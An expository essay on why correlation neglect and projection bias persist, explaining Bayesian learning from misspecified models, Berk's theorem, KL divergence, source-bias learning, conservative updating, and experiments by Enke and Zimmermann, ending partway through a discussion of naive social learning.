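# Why projection bias and correlation neglect survive Bayesian learning from wrong models

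## The two biases and the puzzle of their survival

Correlation neglect and projection bias are systematic errors of judgement studied in behavioural economics. Correlation neglect means treating pieces of information as more independent than they are, so that the same evidence counts more than once. Projection bias means exaggerating how much other people, or one's own future self, resemble one's present self. People have many chances to make both errors and see a good deal of evidence that they have made them, yet they keep making them. Much of the recent theory models these people as reasoning correctly from what they see, but starting from an assumption that no observation can dislodge.

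### Counting the same news twice

An everyday example of correlation neglect comes from reading the news. Suppose three newspapers rewrite the same press agency dispatch, which says that a local factory is about to close. Someone who reads all three papers has only one piece of evidence. If she feels three times as well informed, she has counted the dispatch three times. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, call this a double-counting problem and point out that it arises just as readily in conversation, where several friends may offer the same opinion because they have all talked to the same acquaintance.

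The correlation that matters here is between the sources' mistakes. Three reporters who each visited the factory would also tend to agree, because they are describing the same factory, and a reader would be right to take their agreement as strong confirmation. Newspapers that rewrite one dispatch are all wrong whenever the agency is wrong, so their agreement confirms very little. Firms can also overlook this kind of correlation. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) cites an example from work by Hansen, Misra and Pai, in which several sellers run algorithmic price experiments in one market at the same time. The experiments affect each other, so their results are correlated, but the sellers may treat them as independent.

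### Three things people project

Economists call several errors projection bias. These errors are easy to confuse because in each one, people use themselves as the standard for judging something else.

The best-known version of projection bias concerns people's own future tastes. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, observed that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. Someone planning a summer holiday during a cold winter knows that summer will be hot, but still picks too warm a destination. A hungry diner orders too much. A non-smoker expects cigarettes to create some craving, but less than they do. In each case the prediction lies somewhere between the person's present taste and her actual future taste. The definition applies whatever causes the change, so it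 covers both habits that build up over years and appetites that come and go within an hour.

People also project their tastes onto other people. Loewenstein and colleagues connect this with the error about one's own future, since a person who cannot foresee how she would feel in another position will misjudge those who are in it. Their main case is the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more once one owns it. A buyer who does not foresee her own attachment will underestimate the price at which the owner would sell, the owner will overestimate what buyers would pay, and a trade that would have suited both may fall through. Similarly, poor people may expect the rich to give more to charity than they do, because they imagine being rich with their current tastes, and may then think badly of the rich for giving less.

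A person who projects her information onto others exaggerates how much of it they have. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, credit the formal treatment of this error to Madarász and distinguish it from taste projection, which Gagnon-Bartsch has written about separately.

He and Libgober study a version of information projection in which two competing firms each receive a private, imperfect estimate of the day's demand before deciding how much to produce. The errors in the two estimates may share a common part, whose size is measured by a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the errors are unrelated, and at 1 both firms hold the same estimate. A firm that overestimates this number has projection bias, because it thinks its rival has seen much the same information as it has, while a firm that underestimates it has correlation neglect. Either firm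 judges demand correctly given its own estimate, but misjudges its rival's estimate and therefore how much the rival will produce.

On this one scale the two biases are opposites, so no firm can have both at once. That does not hold for the other senses of projection. The same person can count one news dispatch three times and, when shopping hungry, overestimate how much food they will want later.

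### Priors, and what they leave out

Economists describe the learner as a Bayesian, a person who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that they can say precisely what it would take to unlearn such an error. Suppose that before a reader opens a newspaper, she thinks the factory has a 20% chance of closing. This is her prior. Suppose too that the agency sends out a closure story for 80% of the factories that are about to close and, by mistake, for 20% of those that are not. These two figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. Among 100 such factories, 20 are closing, and 16 of them get a story. The other 80 are staying open, and 16 of them also get a story. So once the reader has seen the story, she should think the factory has a 50% chance of closing, which is her posterior.

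If the other two newspapers print whatever the agency sends, reading them should leave her at 50%. If she takes them for separate reports, she applies the rule twice more with the same likelihoods and arrives first at 80% and then at 94%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about where the reports came from.

Whether she could find that out depends on the support of her prior, which is roughly the set of hypotheses to which she gives positive probability. Suppose two readers are both mistaken about the newspapers. One thinks it 99% likely that the three papers gather their news separately and 1% likely that they all copy the agency. The other is certain that they work separately. Now all three papers announce a closure, and the factory stays open. Three separate newsrooms, each with a 20% rate of false alarms, would all make that mistake in fewer than one case in a hundred. If they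 all copy a single agency with the same rate, they make it in one case out of five, which is 25 times as often. After one such mistake the first reader gives about 20% probability to a common source, and after a second about 86%, so she can correct a prior that was badly wrong. The second reader puts both mistakes down to coincidence and keeps her belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by a likelihood, and her prior probability of a common source is zero. A belief held with probability one is dogmatic in this sense, though the person who holds it need not be stubborn and may never have considered the question.

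Whether the error lasts therefore depends on whether a person gives the truth a probability of 1% or exactly zero, and one may doubt that real people assign exact zeros. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that their assumption may look "knife edge" for this reason, since in their framework a person who gave the truth any positive probability would notice her error in the long run. They argue that zero may correctly describe someone who has never thought of the alternative. That seems plausible for the newspaper reader, who never considers a common source. It is less obviously right for someone who has been told about her mistake.

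The set of hypotheses that a learner treats as possible is her model. (*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* also uses "model", but an earlier version of this work by He and Libgober used "theory".) A model is misspecified if it does not include the process that produces the data. This is a stronger condition than being mistaken, since the reader with the 1% doubt was mistaken even though her model was not misspecified.

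Misspecification need not come from a psychological bias either. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, mention people who deliberately use a simplified model because the true environment is too complex to represent. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, illustrate oversimplification with income tax. Under a progressive tax, the rate rises with income. A worker who believes the tax is flat calculates her average rate from her total bill and assumes the same rate applies to her next hour's pay. The rate on that hour is actually higher, so she works too much.

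The tax example also shows that a person with a misspecified model can learn a great deal. The worker's flat rate is a free parameter, meaning that she is uncertain about it and estimates it from data, and more tax bills will improve her estimate. She will not learn that the rate rises, because none of her hypotheses allows for it. He and Libgober distinguish flexible models of this kind from models that contain a single fixed belief about how the world works, which data cannot change. Their competing firms have flexible models. Each firm is certain, rightly or wrongly, about the correlation between its own estimate and its rival's, but unsure how strongly the market price falls when supply rises. It keeps revising its belief about the price response, and an error about the correlation distorts its conclusions.

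Projection onto one's own future tastes fits this description badly, because the model that Loewenstein and colleagues proposed for it in 2003 does not describe a Bayesian with a fixed wrong prior. In their model, a woman who is hungry at six o'clock and full at seven makes two different predictions about her appetite next Saturday, although she has learned nothing about Saturday in the meantime, and no single prior can produce both predictions. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues therefore class the model apart from the Bayesian ones, with theories in which a person's beliefs are inconsistent from one period to the next. They show that some errors in that group can be put in Bayesian form with a little work, using the example of people who overestimate their future self-control. Still, results about misspecified models apply more directly to correlation neglect and to projection onto other people's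 information than to projection onto one's own future tastes.

### Why the errors ought to fade

A Bayesian whose model contains the truth eventually learns it, at least in simple settings. Esponda and Pouzo state the standard result for a learner who watches a long series of independent observations from one unchanging process, where her actions don't affect what she observes. If her prior gives some weight to every part of a model that contains the true process, and no other hypothesis in the model predicts the same data, her posterior eventually concentrates on the truth. The accuracy of her prior affects only how long this takes.

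Informally, too, it seems reasonable to expect people to notice when their experience keeps contradicting their beliefs. This version of the same expectation makes economists reluctant to build on errors that never go away. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues illustrate it with someone who has the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck due, and who will therefore see more long runs than she expects. Similarly, someone unaware of his lack of self-control will keep indulging himself more than he had planned.

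People often do not learn from experience. In an example from the same authors, farmers in Zambia go through a hungry season year after year, although they could avoid it by budgeting their spending. Projection onto one's own future tastes is at least as persistent. Loewenstein and colleagues find it significant that people make this error even about hunger, since few can lack experience of being hungry or of feeling full after a meal. They leave open how far experience weakens the bias, but they infer that it "does not disappear with experience". They also note that people are partly aware of it. Folk advice warns against shopping on an empty stomach and tells angry people to count to ten before they answer. A person can evidently accept the general rule and still make the error on a particular evening, so simple ignorance is an unsatisfying explanation.

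Economists have proposed four mutually compatible answers. The most direct is that the learner's prior excludes the truth. Fudenberg and Lanzani note that standard Bayesian theory then predicts that the misspecification will last forever, while the learner's other beliefs settle on whatever fits the data least badly, in a sense that the statistician Berk defined precisely in 1966.

The learner's own actions may also keep her from learning the truth. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that a Bayesian with a correct model and no dogmatic belief can settle on a false conclusion because her choices vary too little to produce the data that would correct her. A companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), shows that false beliefs can persist even when she experiments on purpose.

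A learner may also not look at the evidence that would correct her. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe a patient who is sure that she rarely gets over a cold quickly without her medicine, so she doesn't keep track of the colds she leaves untreated, which would prove her wrong.

Finally, people who make the error may do better than their rivals, in which case it spreads whether or not anyone could have detected it. *Higher-Order Beliefs and (Mis)learning from Prices* (He and Libgober, 2025) finds that exaggerating the correlation between its own information and a rival's helps a firm that has to learn from market prices how strongly price responds to supply, but hurts a firm that already knows.

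## What a Bayesian learns when the prior excludes the truth

A learner whose model leaves out the truth usually settles on whichever hypothesis in the model fits the data best. In Berk's 1966 theorem, the measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

### How badly a hypothesis fits

Suppose a coin is fair, and consider the hypothesis that it lands heads 60% of the time. A tail is evidence against this hypothesis, because tails have probability 0.5 under the truth and only 0.4 under the hypothesis. The natural logarithm of that ratio, log(0.5/0.4), is 0.223. A head is evidence for the hypothesis, and its log ratio, log(0.5/0.6), is −0.182. A fair coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the log ratio averages 0.0204 per flip in favour of the truth. This average is the KL divergence of the hypothesis from the truth.

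In general, let q(Y) be the probability of an observation Y under the true process Q, and let qθ(Y) be its probability under hypothesis θ. Then

KL(Q‖Qθ) = E[ log( q(Y) / qθ(Y) ) ],

where E stands for the average over the observations that the true process produces. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the truth, and positive otherwise.

Kullback-Leibler divergence differs from ordinary distance because a hypothesis can be numerically closer to the truth and still have a larger divergence. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a hypothesis of 99% is closer to the truth than one of 80%, but it fits much worse, with a divergence of 0.144 against 0.037. Under the 99% hypothesis, tails should turn up once in a hundred flips, but they actually turn up ten times as often.

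### Berk's theorem

Esponda and Pouzo give a version of the theorem that includes the speed of learning. As in the standard result for correct models, the observations are independent and the learner's actions do not affect them. Take any closed set C of hypotheses that leaves out the best-fitting ones. Let ρ be the difference between the smallest KL divergence in C and the smallest in the whole model. After t observations, the posterior probability of C is at most

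L · exp(−t(ρ − εₜ)),

where L is a constant and εₜ shrinks to zero. The weight on worse-fitting hypotheses therefore falls exponentially, and it falls faster the worse they fit. If one hypothesis fits best, the posterior concentrates on it. The usual result for a learner whose model contains the truth is a special case, since the truth has a divergence of zero.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, under which the odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio for each observation. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average log likelihood ratio approaches the difference between the two hypotheses' KL divergences, so the sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations and the odds grow exponentially. The prior odds add only a constant to the sum, which the evidence eventually outweighs. Extending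 the argument to a whole range of hypotheses requires that the averages converge for all the hypotheses together and that the prior put some weight close to the best-fitting one.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a fair coin and a learner who thinks the probability of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The divergences of these values are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so her belief converges to 0.6, which has the smallest. As the flips accumulate, she becomes practically certain of this false value. If half of the first 100 flips are heads, the odds of 0.6 against 0.3, the next-best value, rise about 800-fold. If half of the first 1,000 are heads, they rise by a factor of about 10²⁹.

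Beliefs need not settle if two hypotheses fit equally well. Suppose the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads and starts with equal odds. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. A lead of five heads gives odds of 243 to 1. In an endless series of fair flips, the lead keeps returning to zero, but it also passes every limit in both directions. The learner will therefore keep switching between being almost sure of 0.75 and almost sure of 0.25, and different starting odds would not change this. She will seldom feel unsure, because after 10,000 flips the average lead is about 80 in one direction or the other, which is enough for near certainty.

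These errors also arise without Bayesian reasoning. As Esponda and Pouzo note, White proved in 1982 that maximum likelihood, a standard non-Bayesian method, selects the same best-fitting hypotheses from the same kind of data.

### A tiny prior and a prior of zero

Now suppose a learner gives the fair coin a prior probability of one in a million and gives the rest to 0.6. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, and the log odds in favor of the truth rise by 0.0204 per flip on average, so she needs about 680 flips to reach even odds. With a prior of one in a billion, a thousand times smaller, she would need about 1,015 flips, only about 340 more. With a prior of exactly zero, she would never reach even odds, however many flips she saw.

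When a model contains a continuous range of hypotheses, a learner can give the truth zero probability and still learn it. If she spreads her prior evenly over every value from 0 to 1 for a coin's chance of heads, she gives the exact value 0.5 a probability of zero. She will still learn that a fair coin is fair, because she gives positive probability to every small interval around 0.5. Learning depends on whether the prior puts weight on hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is close to zero. In models with infinitely many parameters, a prior can appear to cover every possibility but put no weight on hypotheses this close to the truth, as in the 1986 examples by Diaconis and Freedman that Esponda and Pouzo cite. A person could therefore be unable to learn the truth even though none of her beliefs looks dogmatic.

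A Bayesian learner can become almost certain of one hypothesis even when none of her hypotheses fits the data. Suppose she allows only the values 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the probability of heads, and she sees 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips. If the probability were 0.6, she should have seen about 6,000 heads, and the shortfall of 1,000 is about 20 standard deviations. Yet her posterior on 0.6 is almost exactly one. Bayes' rule divides the probability of the data under each hypothesis by the total across the model, so only the relative sizes of these probabilities affect the posteriors. If every hypothesis made the data a trillion times less likely, the posteriors would be the same.

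A Bayesian who is certain that one of her hypotheses is true has no reason to ask whether the best one is good enough, so she does not discover that they are all wrong. In the theory they review, Esponda and Pouzo explicitly assume that the learner never considers that her model may be wrong. Other economists let people test their models and switch, which requires more than applying Bayes' rule within a fixed model.

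### Where a fixed error ends up

The coin models have a single unknown. When a learner also treats some quantities as known, as the competing firms do with the correlation between their estimates, an error in her beliefs about those quantities distorts what she learns about the rest. *Learning Source Biases* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies this for a person who uses several sources of information. She is certain but mistaken about how biased the familiar sources are, and she uses them to judge the unfamiliar ones.

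Their main example is a manager who estimates the productivity of minority employees. Each source gives an employee a score, which equals her true productivity plus the source's bias plus a random error. Productivity has a mean of zero and a variance of one. As a simple case, suppose the firm's old rating algorithm scores these employees one unit too low, but the manager is certain that it is impartial. Its random errors also have a variance of one. A new committee member is impartial, and the manager has an open mind about whether she is biased.

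The algorithm's scores average −1, but the manager's model implies an average of zero. He has ruled out bias in the algorithm, so he attributes the shortfall to low productivity and random error. Because these vary equally, he attributes half to each, and in the long run he underestimates the employees by half a unit on average. The committee member's scores average zero, half a unit above his own estimate, so he wrongly concludes that she favours the employees by that amount. He is also certain that average productivity is zero, so he has to explain the persistent shortfall as continued bad luck.

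He and colleagues give a formula for any number of familiar sources with independent errors. Let Δᵢ be the bias that the manager attributes to familiar source i minus its true bias, and let νᵢ be the source's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its random error. The manager overestimates the bias of every unfamiliar source by

Δ̄ = (ν₁Δ₁ + … + ν_MΔ_M) / (1 + ν₁ + … + ν_M),

where M is the number of familiar sources, and he underestimates productivity by the same amount. In the example, this gives 1/2. If the algorithm had a precision of four, the result would be 0.8, because he could blame less of the shortfall on random error. Making a source more precise can thus do harm if the person is wrong about its bias.

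The formula does not include the unfamiliar sources. The manager could appoint a hundred impartial committee members and still underestimate the employees by half a unit, because he would adjust each newcomer's scores to fit his existing view. From this, He and colleagues conclude that adding lesser-known evaluators from the minority group would not reduce underpayment in this way, though they allow that it might help in other ways.

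Correcting one error can also make the manager's estimate less accurate. Suppose he trusts a second rater who scores the employees 0.4 units too high, with the same precision as the algorithm. The rater's error partly offsets the algorithm's, and he underestimates the employees by 0.2. If he learns about the rater's bias but not the algorithm's, he underestimates them by 0.33.

When the manager is also unsure how noisy the sources are, he can attribute some of the conflict to noise. Work by He and colleagues shows that the manager then overestimates the noise in the scores, while his beliefs about bias stay the same. Since he gives every score less weight, his estimates become less distorted. In the example with only the algorithm and the new member, the average error falls from one half to one third. This further complicates training to reduce bias. By their formula, cutting his mistake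 about the algorithm from 3 units to 1.5 would raise the average error from 0.27 to 0.35, because the scores would seem more consistent and he would rely on them more.

These results are theoretical, and the exact formulas depend on a linear model, but the paper suggests a way to test them. If the theory is right, the pay gap between minority and majority employees should change when familiar sources become more precise, but not when unfamiliar sources do.

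### Writing a bias as a wrong model

Psychologists more often describe a bias by how people react to news, such as by changing their minds too much, but Berk's theorem needs a set of hypotheses and the probabilities that each gives to the data. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, show when one description can be translated into the other. They describe a biased person by an updating rule, which gives her posterior after each possible signal, and a forecast, which gives the probabilities she assigns to her possible posteriors before the signal arrives.

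Extending the factory example shows why the updating rule is not enough. As before, the prior probability of closure is 20%, and the agency sends a closure story for 80% of the factories that are about to close and 20% of the others. Two newspapers print whatever the agency sends, except that occasionally one of them leaves a story out.

Ann thinks the papers gather their news separately. If both report a closure, she thinks it 80% likely, and if neither does, 1.5%. If they disagree, she stays at 20%. Beth knows that both papers rely on the agency, but she overestimates its accuracy. She thinks it sends out a story for 94% of closing factories and 6% of the others, which leads her to the same probabilities as Ann when the papers agree. Suppose she ignores disagreements and so also stays at 20% when they occur. The two women then draw the same conclusion from every combination of reports,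 but their models differ, since Ann expects the papers to disagree about a third of the time while Beth expects them to hardly ever disagree. An experimenter who recorded only their conclusions could not tell which mistake each was making, but could find out by asking what they expected to read.

Bohren and Hauser prove that an updating rule and a forecast together determine the misspecified model, apart from differences that don't affect beliefs. They also give the two conditions under which such a model exists. One is that the forecast must be plausible, meaning the posteriors a person expects must average to her prior. Someone who expects the news to make her more optimistic on average cannot be a Bayesian, since a Bayesian would already be more optimistic.

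The other condition, which Bohren and Hauser call "no unexpected beliefs", requires her forecast to cover the same posteriors that her updating rule can produce. Suppose Beth double-counted the dispatch but expected to handle it correctly. Leaving the rare disagreements aside, she would expect to end up at 50% or 6%, but would then reach 80%, which she had given no chance. No misspecified model of the kind they allow can represent her. When signals vary continuously, such naive forecasts often meet the condition, because correct and biased updating can then produce the same range of posteriors.

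When both conditions hold, the model can be calculated directly. The probability a person assigns to a signal in a given state equals her forecast probability of that signal, multiplied by her posterior for the state after receiving it and divided by her prior for the state. Beth expects to read of a closure in about 23.5% of cases. Multiplying this by her posterior of 0.8 and dividing by her prior of 0.2 gives 94%, the probability she assigns to reading of a closure if factories are closing.

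A person who kept records might discover some of these errors. *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, calls a model "introspection-proof" if its holder would see no inconsistency even with unlimited data. This requires the person to be right about how often each signal arrives. Beth is wrong about this, because the agency really sends out a closure story in 32% of cases. Over many factories, her posteriors would average about 27%, although she started each time at 20%. Her error can last only if she never compares these two numbers, or compares them and blames chance for the difference.

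Bohren and Hauser construct a model for a given prior, but some biases need a different model each time the person's belief changes. Beth's 94% and 6% work for any prior, but confirmation bias, the habit of misreading evidence that contradicts one's current view, generally needs a model that changes with that view. Berk's theorem assumes a fixed set of hypotheses, so it does not apply directly. Using more general results, Bohren and Hauser show that someone with strong confirmation bias who learns alone can become certain of a falsehood, whatever her forecast. When people also learn from each other's choices, the forecast matters. In one example, people who expect an uninformative signal only 1% of the time can all become certain of the wrong answer. If they expect one 50% of the time, their beliefs may cycle instead.

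### Learners who move only part of the way

People in experiments often revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. With a correct model this mainly slows learning down, but with a misspecified one it can lead to a different destination. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a conservative learner whose new belief is a weighted average of her old belief and the Bayesian posterior:

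new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior.

The weight γ shrinks as observations accumulate, but slowly enough that the learner never stops learning. Her predictions provably converge to the best-fitting mixture of her hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the best-fitting single hypothesis, if it is unique.

With the fair coin and the hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75, the Bayesian swings between the two for ever, while the conservative learner ends up giving each a probability of one half and so correctly predicts heads with probability 0.5. Suppose she gives 0.75 a probability of 80%. A Bayesian would move to 92% after a head or 57% after a tail. These average about 75%, which is a pull back towards one half, but the jumps are large enough to overwhelm it. With a weight of 1% on the Bayesian update, the conservative learner moves only to 80.1% or 79.8%. Over many small steps,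 the random movements largely cancel and the pull towards one half remains.

Bervoets and colleagues give an example of correlation neglect in which a person believes that diet and sleep affect health independently, although diet also affects sleep. Each of her hypotheses treats the two as unrelated, but her predictions can still correlate them because she averages over the hypotheses. Suppose that under one hypothesis 90% of people eat well and 90% sleep well, and under another 10% eat well and 10% sleep well. If she gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, she predicts that 41% of people do both, compared with the 25% she would predict if the two were unrelated. They show that a conservative learner with a rich enough set of such hypotheses comes to predict the correlation correctly, even though none of her hypotheses includes it.

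Mixing models cannot help if no mixture of them matches the truth. Someone who thinks a fair coin's probability of heads must be either 0.6 or 0.9 will end up at 0.6 whichever way she updates.

Conservative updating can also do harm when the learner wants to identify the state of the world, not just predict signals. Bervoets and colleagues consider two states and a signal that is high two thirds of the time in the true state. A Bayesian who thinks the signal is high 90% of the time in the true state and 10% in the other becomes certain of the true state despite her wrong model, while a conservative learner with the same model gives it a probability of only 17/24. If the two figures are swapped, the Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the conservative learner still gives the true one a probability of 7/24.

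Not every kind of caution gives this protection. Some statisticians recommend a generalized Bayes rule, which weakens each piece of evidence by raising its likelihood to a power between zero and one. Bervoets and colleagues argue that when one hypothesis fits best, this rule leads to the same final belief as ordinary Bayesian updating. They cite Benjamin's 2019 review of experiments, which found that people underreact more as the number of observations grows. This is consistent with a shrinking weight γ, but likelihoods raised to a falling power would produce a similar pattern, so the finding does not establish that people update in the way that would protect them from a wrong model.

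## Correlation neglect and the double counting of evidence

Correlation neglect suits the theory of wrong models well, because one false belief, that sources err independently, is enough to produce it. Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity. Each has an unbiased error with variance v, and any two errors have correlation c. The average of the n estimates then has variance

v(1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

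The formula comes from the variance of the summed errors, which has n variance terms equal to v and n(n − 1) covariance terms equal to cv. Averaging divides this total by n². Someone who neglects the correlation sets c to zero and believes the variance is v/n. With four sources and a correlation of 0.5, the true variance is 0.625v, but she believes it is 0.25v.

Her estimate is as good as anyone's in this case, since a simple average is the best way to combine equally accurate and equally correlated sources, but she trusts it too much. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range that she expects to contain the truth 95% of the time contains it only 78% of the time. Her overconfidence grows with the number of sources. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources provide slightly less information than two independent ones, but she treats all hundred as independent.

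Overconfidence of this kind also makes opinions more extreme. Suppose a voter's prior for the effect of a policy has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and v is also one. If four sources with a correlation of 0.5 report an average effect of 1, she should move to 0.62, but if she neglects the correlation she moves to 0.8. With sixteen sources the figures are 0.65 and 0.94, so following more news widens the gap. Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015) used correlation neglect to explain overconfidence in political behaviour, and *Social Learning with Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2018) cites their conclusion that it can lead to ideological extremeness. But a voter who overestimates the precision of her information for any other reason would also move too far, so a link between confidence and extreme views would not by itself show that correlation neglect was the cause.

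*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same assumption about a person who combines her own estimate with an AI system's. If the two estimates overlap, the second adds less than a separate one would, and she also counts the shared part twice.

### What outcomes can teach

Whether experience corrects the overconfidence depends on which outcomes a person records. Suppose a forecaster consults the same four sources every week and later finds out the truth. She is certain that the sources' errors are independent, but she treats v as a free parameter.

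If she writes down each source's error, her best-fitting value of v is the average squared error of a single source, which is correct. But she still believes that the average of the four sources has a variance of 0.25v, so she remains just as overconfident. Her notes show the correlation, since the four errors tend to have the same sign, but none of her hypotheses allows for it, so she has to attribute the pattern to chance.

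If she records only the error of the average, she finds a variance of 0.625v. In her model, this is a quarter of the variance of a single source, so she estimates the single-source variance at 2.5 times its true value. The table shows how well each forecaster then judges an average of one, four or sixteen such sources.

| Number of sources | True variance of the average | Belief after recording every error | Belief after recording the average's error |
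|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | v | 2.5v |
| 4 | 0.625v | 0.25v | 0.625v |
| 16 | 0.53v | 0.06v | 0.16v |

The second forecaster estimates the variance correctly with four sources, but she is too cautious with one and overconfident with sixteen. If offered twelve more sources, she will expect the variance to fall by three quarters, when it would fall by only 15%. As long as she always consults four, her estimate fits the errors she records perfectly, so she would find nothing wrong even if she tested her model. If she used four sources in half the weeks and sixteen in the others, no single value of v would fit both. She would settle on 5.5 times the true value, which would make her too cautious with four and still overconfident with sixteen.

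### People who knew about the overlap

Nobody had told this forecaster that her sources overlapped, but many people double-counted evidence even when Enke and Zimmermann told them exactly how their sources overlapped.

The participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, guessed how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and unbiased signal of the number. One group saw the four signals. The other group saw A's signal and three messages, which were the averages of A's signal with B's, with C's and with D's. Since the second group knew A's signal, they could work out the other three, so both groups had the same information and should have given the same answers. Before starting, everyone had to pass a quiz that included calculating some of these messages.

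In one task the container held 10 items and the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. Averaging these messages gives A's signal a weight of 62.5% instead of the correct 25%. This makes guesses move too much with A's signal and raises the variance of their errors by 75%, but it does not bias them in either direction over many tasks, because A is as likely to be too high as too low. Neglect therefore makes the estimate less accurate and also distorts the person's confidence in it, whereas with equally correlated sources it distorts only the confidence.

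The median answer to this task was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups' answers differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks. Participants earned money for accuracy. At the basic rate, the second group earned about €2.70 less than the first, almost half of what participants earned on average beyond their attendance fee.

Enke and Zimmermann measure neglect by a number χ. It is 0 for someone who recovers the original signals and 1 for someone who treats every message as an independent signal. If a is A's signal, r the average of the other three signals, and m the average of all four, a person's answer is

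m + (3/8)χ(a − r).

An answer of 9.1 in the example corresponds to a χ of 0.64. Each participant's score was their median χ over the ten tasks. Scores in the second group clustered near 0 and near 1. Their median was 0.68 at the basic rate of pay, compared with 0.05 in the first group. Enke and Zimmermann conclude from the two clusters that most people either handle the correlation correctly or ignore it almost completely.

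The results in the online appendix are less clear-cut. Enke and Zimmermann fit a statistical model with two types of people, which puts only 17% of participants in a group with a χ near zero. The other 83% have a χ of 0.79, but their answers vary widely from task to task. The size of the bias also changed with small changes in procedure. In a repetition that let participants choose when to start after receiving the instructions, the median χ was 0.24.

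Tripling the stakes made people spend more than 20 seconds longer on each task, but the median χ hardly changed, at 0.65. Participants with better school grades and IQ scores neglected the correlation less. Lack of effort therefore seems a poor explanation. The remaining possibilities are that people could not do the arithmetic or did not see what arithmetic to do.

Several other treatments point to the second. With only two computers and one message, neglect disappeared, although this is weak evidence because the message was the right answer. Enke and Zimmermann then kept the two computers but sent three messages, one of which was still the right answer. The arithmetic was no harder, yet χ rose by 0.34 on average. In another version, with the original four computers, participants learned about both the overlapping and the separate messages and switched between them from task to task. The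 median χ fell to 0.02. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do brought the median to 0.09, and advice to work out the average of the computers' signals brought it to zero.

Participants did adjust for some distortions in the numbers they saw. When the intermediaries multiplied their signals by 1.5, almost everyone corrected for it. When machines added a known constant to the overlapping messages, people typically subtracted the constant and then averaged what was left, double-counting A as before.

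These results fit a wrong model, but they make it hard to take a prior of zero on correlation literally. The participants had taken a quiz on the overlap, so they knew something about it, yet a hint that contained no new facts changed their answers. Under Bayes' rule, such a hint should have no effect. It seems to have changed which model people used, and a dogmatic belief in independence describes how they reasoned before the hint.

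Feedback helped much less than the hint. Enke and Zimmermann had 288 people trade assets whose values they had to judge from the same kinds of messages, in markets of four buyers and four sellers who all saw the same messages. After each of ten rounds, the traders learned the true value and their profits. During trading, they could also watch the bids and offers of others, some of whom had interpreted the messages more accurately. Prices in the markets with overlapping messages were too high when A's signal was high and too low when it was low, and neither prices nor beliefs improved over the rounds. Ten rounds is a short time to learn to correct this mistake. For four of the ten sets of signals, ignoring the correlation also produced an estimate closer to the true value than the correct estimate was, so the feedback often rewarded the mistake.

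People also underestimate overlap when they know it is possible and have to judge how likely it is. Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, gave participants signals about their performance in an IQ test and asked whether the signals came from the same source. Two identical signals are more likely to share a source than two different ones, but participants gave this too little weight, especially when the signals were flattering. The theory of dogmatic beliefs does not cover this error, because such people give a common source a positive probability. Their error looks more like poor inference within a model that contains the truth, mixed with a wish to believe good news.

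### Learning from what other people chose

Much of the repeated evidence people see comes from other people's choices. Someone who sees a full restaurant learns something about its food, but some of the diners may have come in because it was already filling up.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when everyone understands that copied choices add no evidence. People decide in turn whether to adopt something new. Each has a private signal that is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. Ann follows her signal, so Bob can infer it from her choice. If both adopt, Carol will adopt even if her own signal is unfavourable, because the evidence from their choices outweighs it. Dan therefore learns nothing new from her choice and is in the same position as she was. This is an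 information cascade, and it can settle on the wrong choice. A little new information can end it, because everyone knows that even the hundredth adopter added nothing to the evidence from the first two.

Eyster and Rabin (2010) consider naive followers, who think that each earlier person acted on a private signal alone. If a hundred people have gone into restaurant A, naive followers believe they have seen a hundred signals in its favour. Eyster and Rabin think people make this mistake because they fail to reason through where other people's beliefs came from, not because they hold a considered opinion about others. Enke and Zimmermann's participants seem to have failed in much the same way.

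Eyster and Rabin show how much damage this does in a setting where people with a correct model always learn the truth eventually. Private signals can be of any strength, and each person's action reveals exactly how likely she thinks each of two states is. A correct Bayesian adds her own signal to the log odds implied by the last person's action. A naive follower adds hers to the sum of the log odds implied by all earlier actions. The third person therefore counts the first signal twice, once from the first action and once from the second, which already contained it. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. In general, person t gives the signal of an earlier person τ a weight of 2^(t−1−τ).

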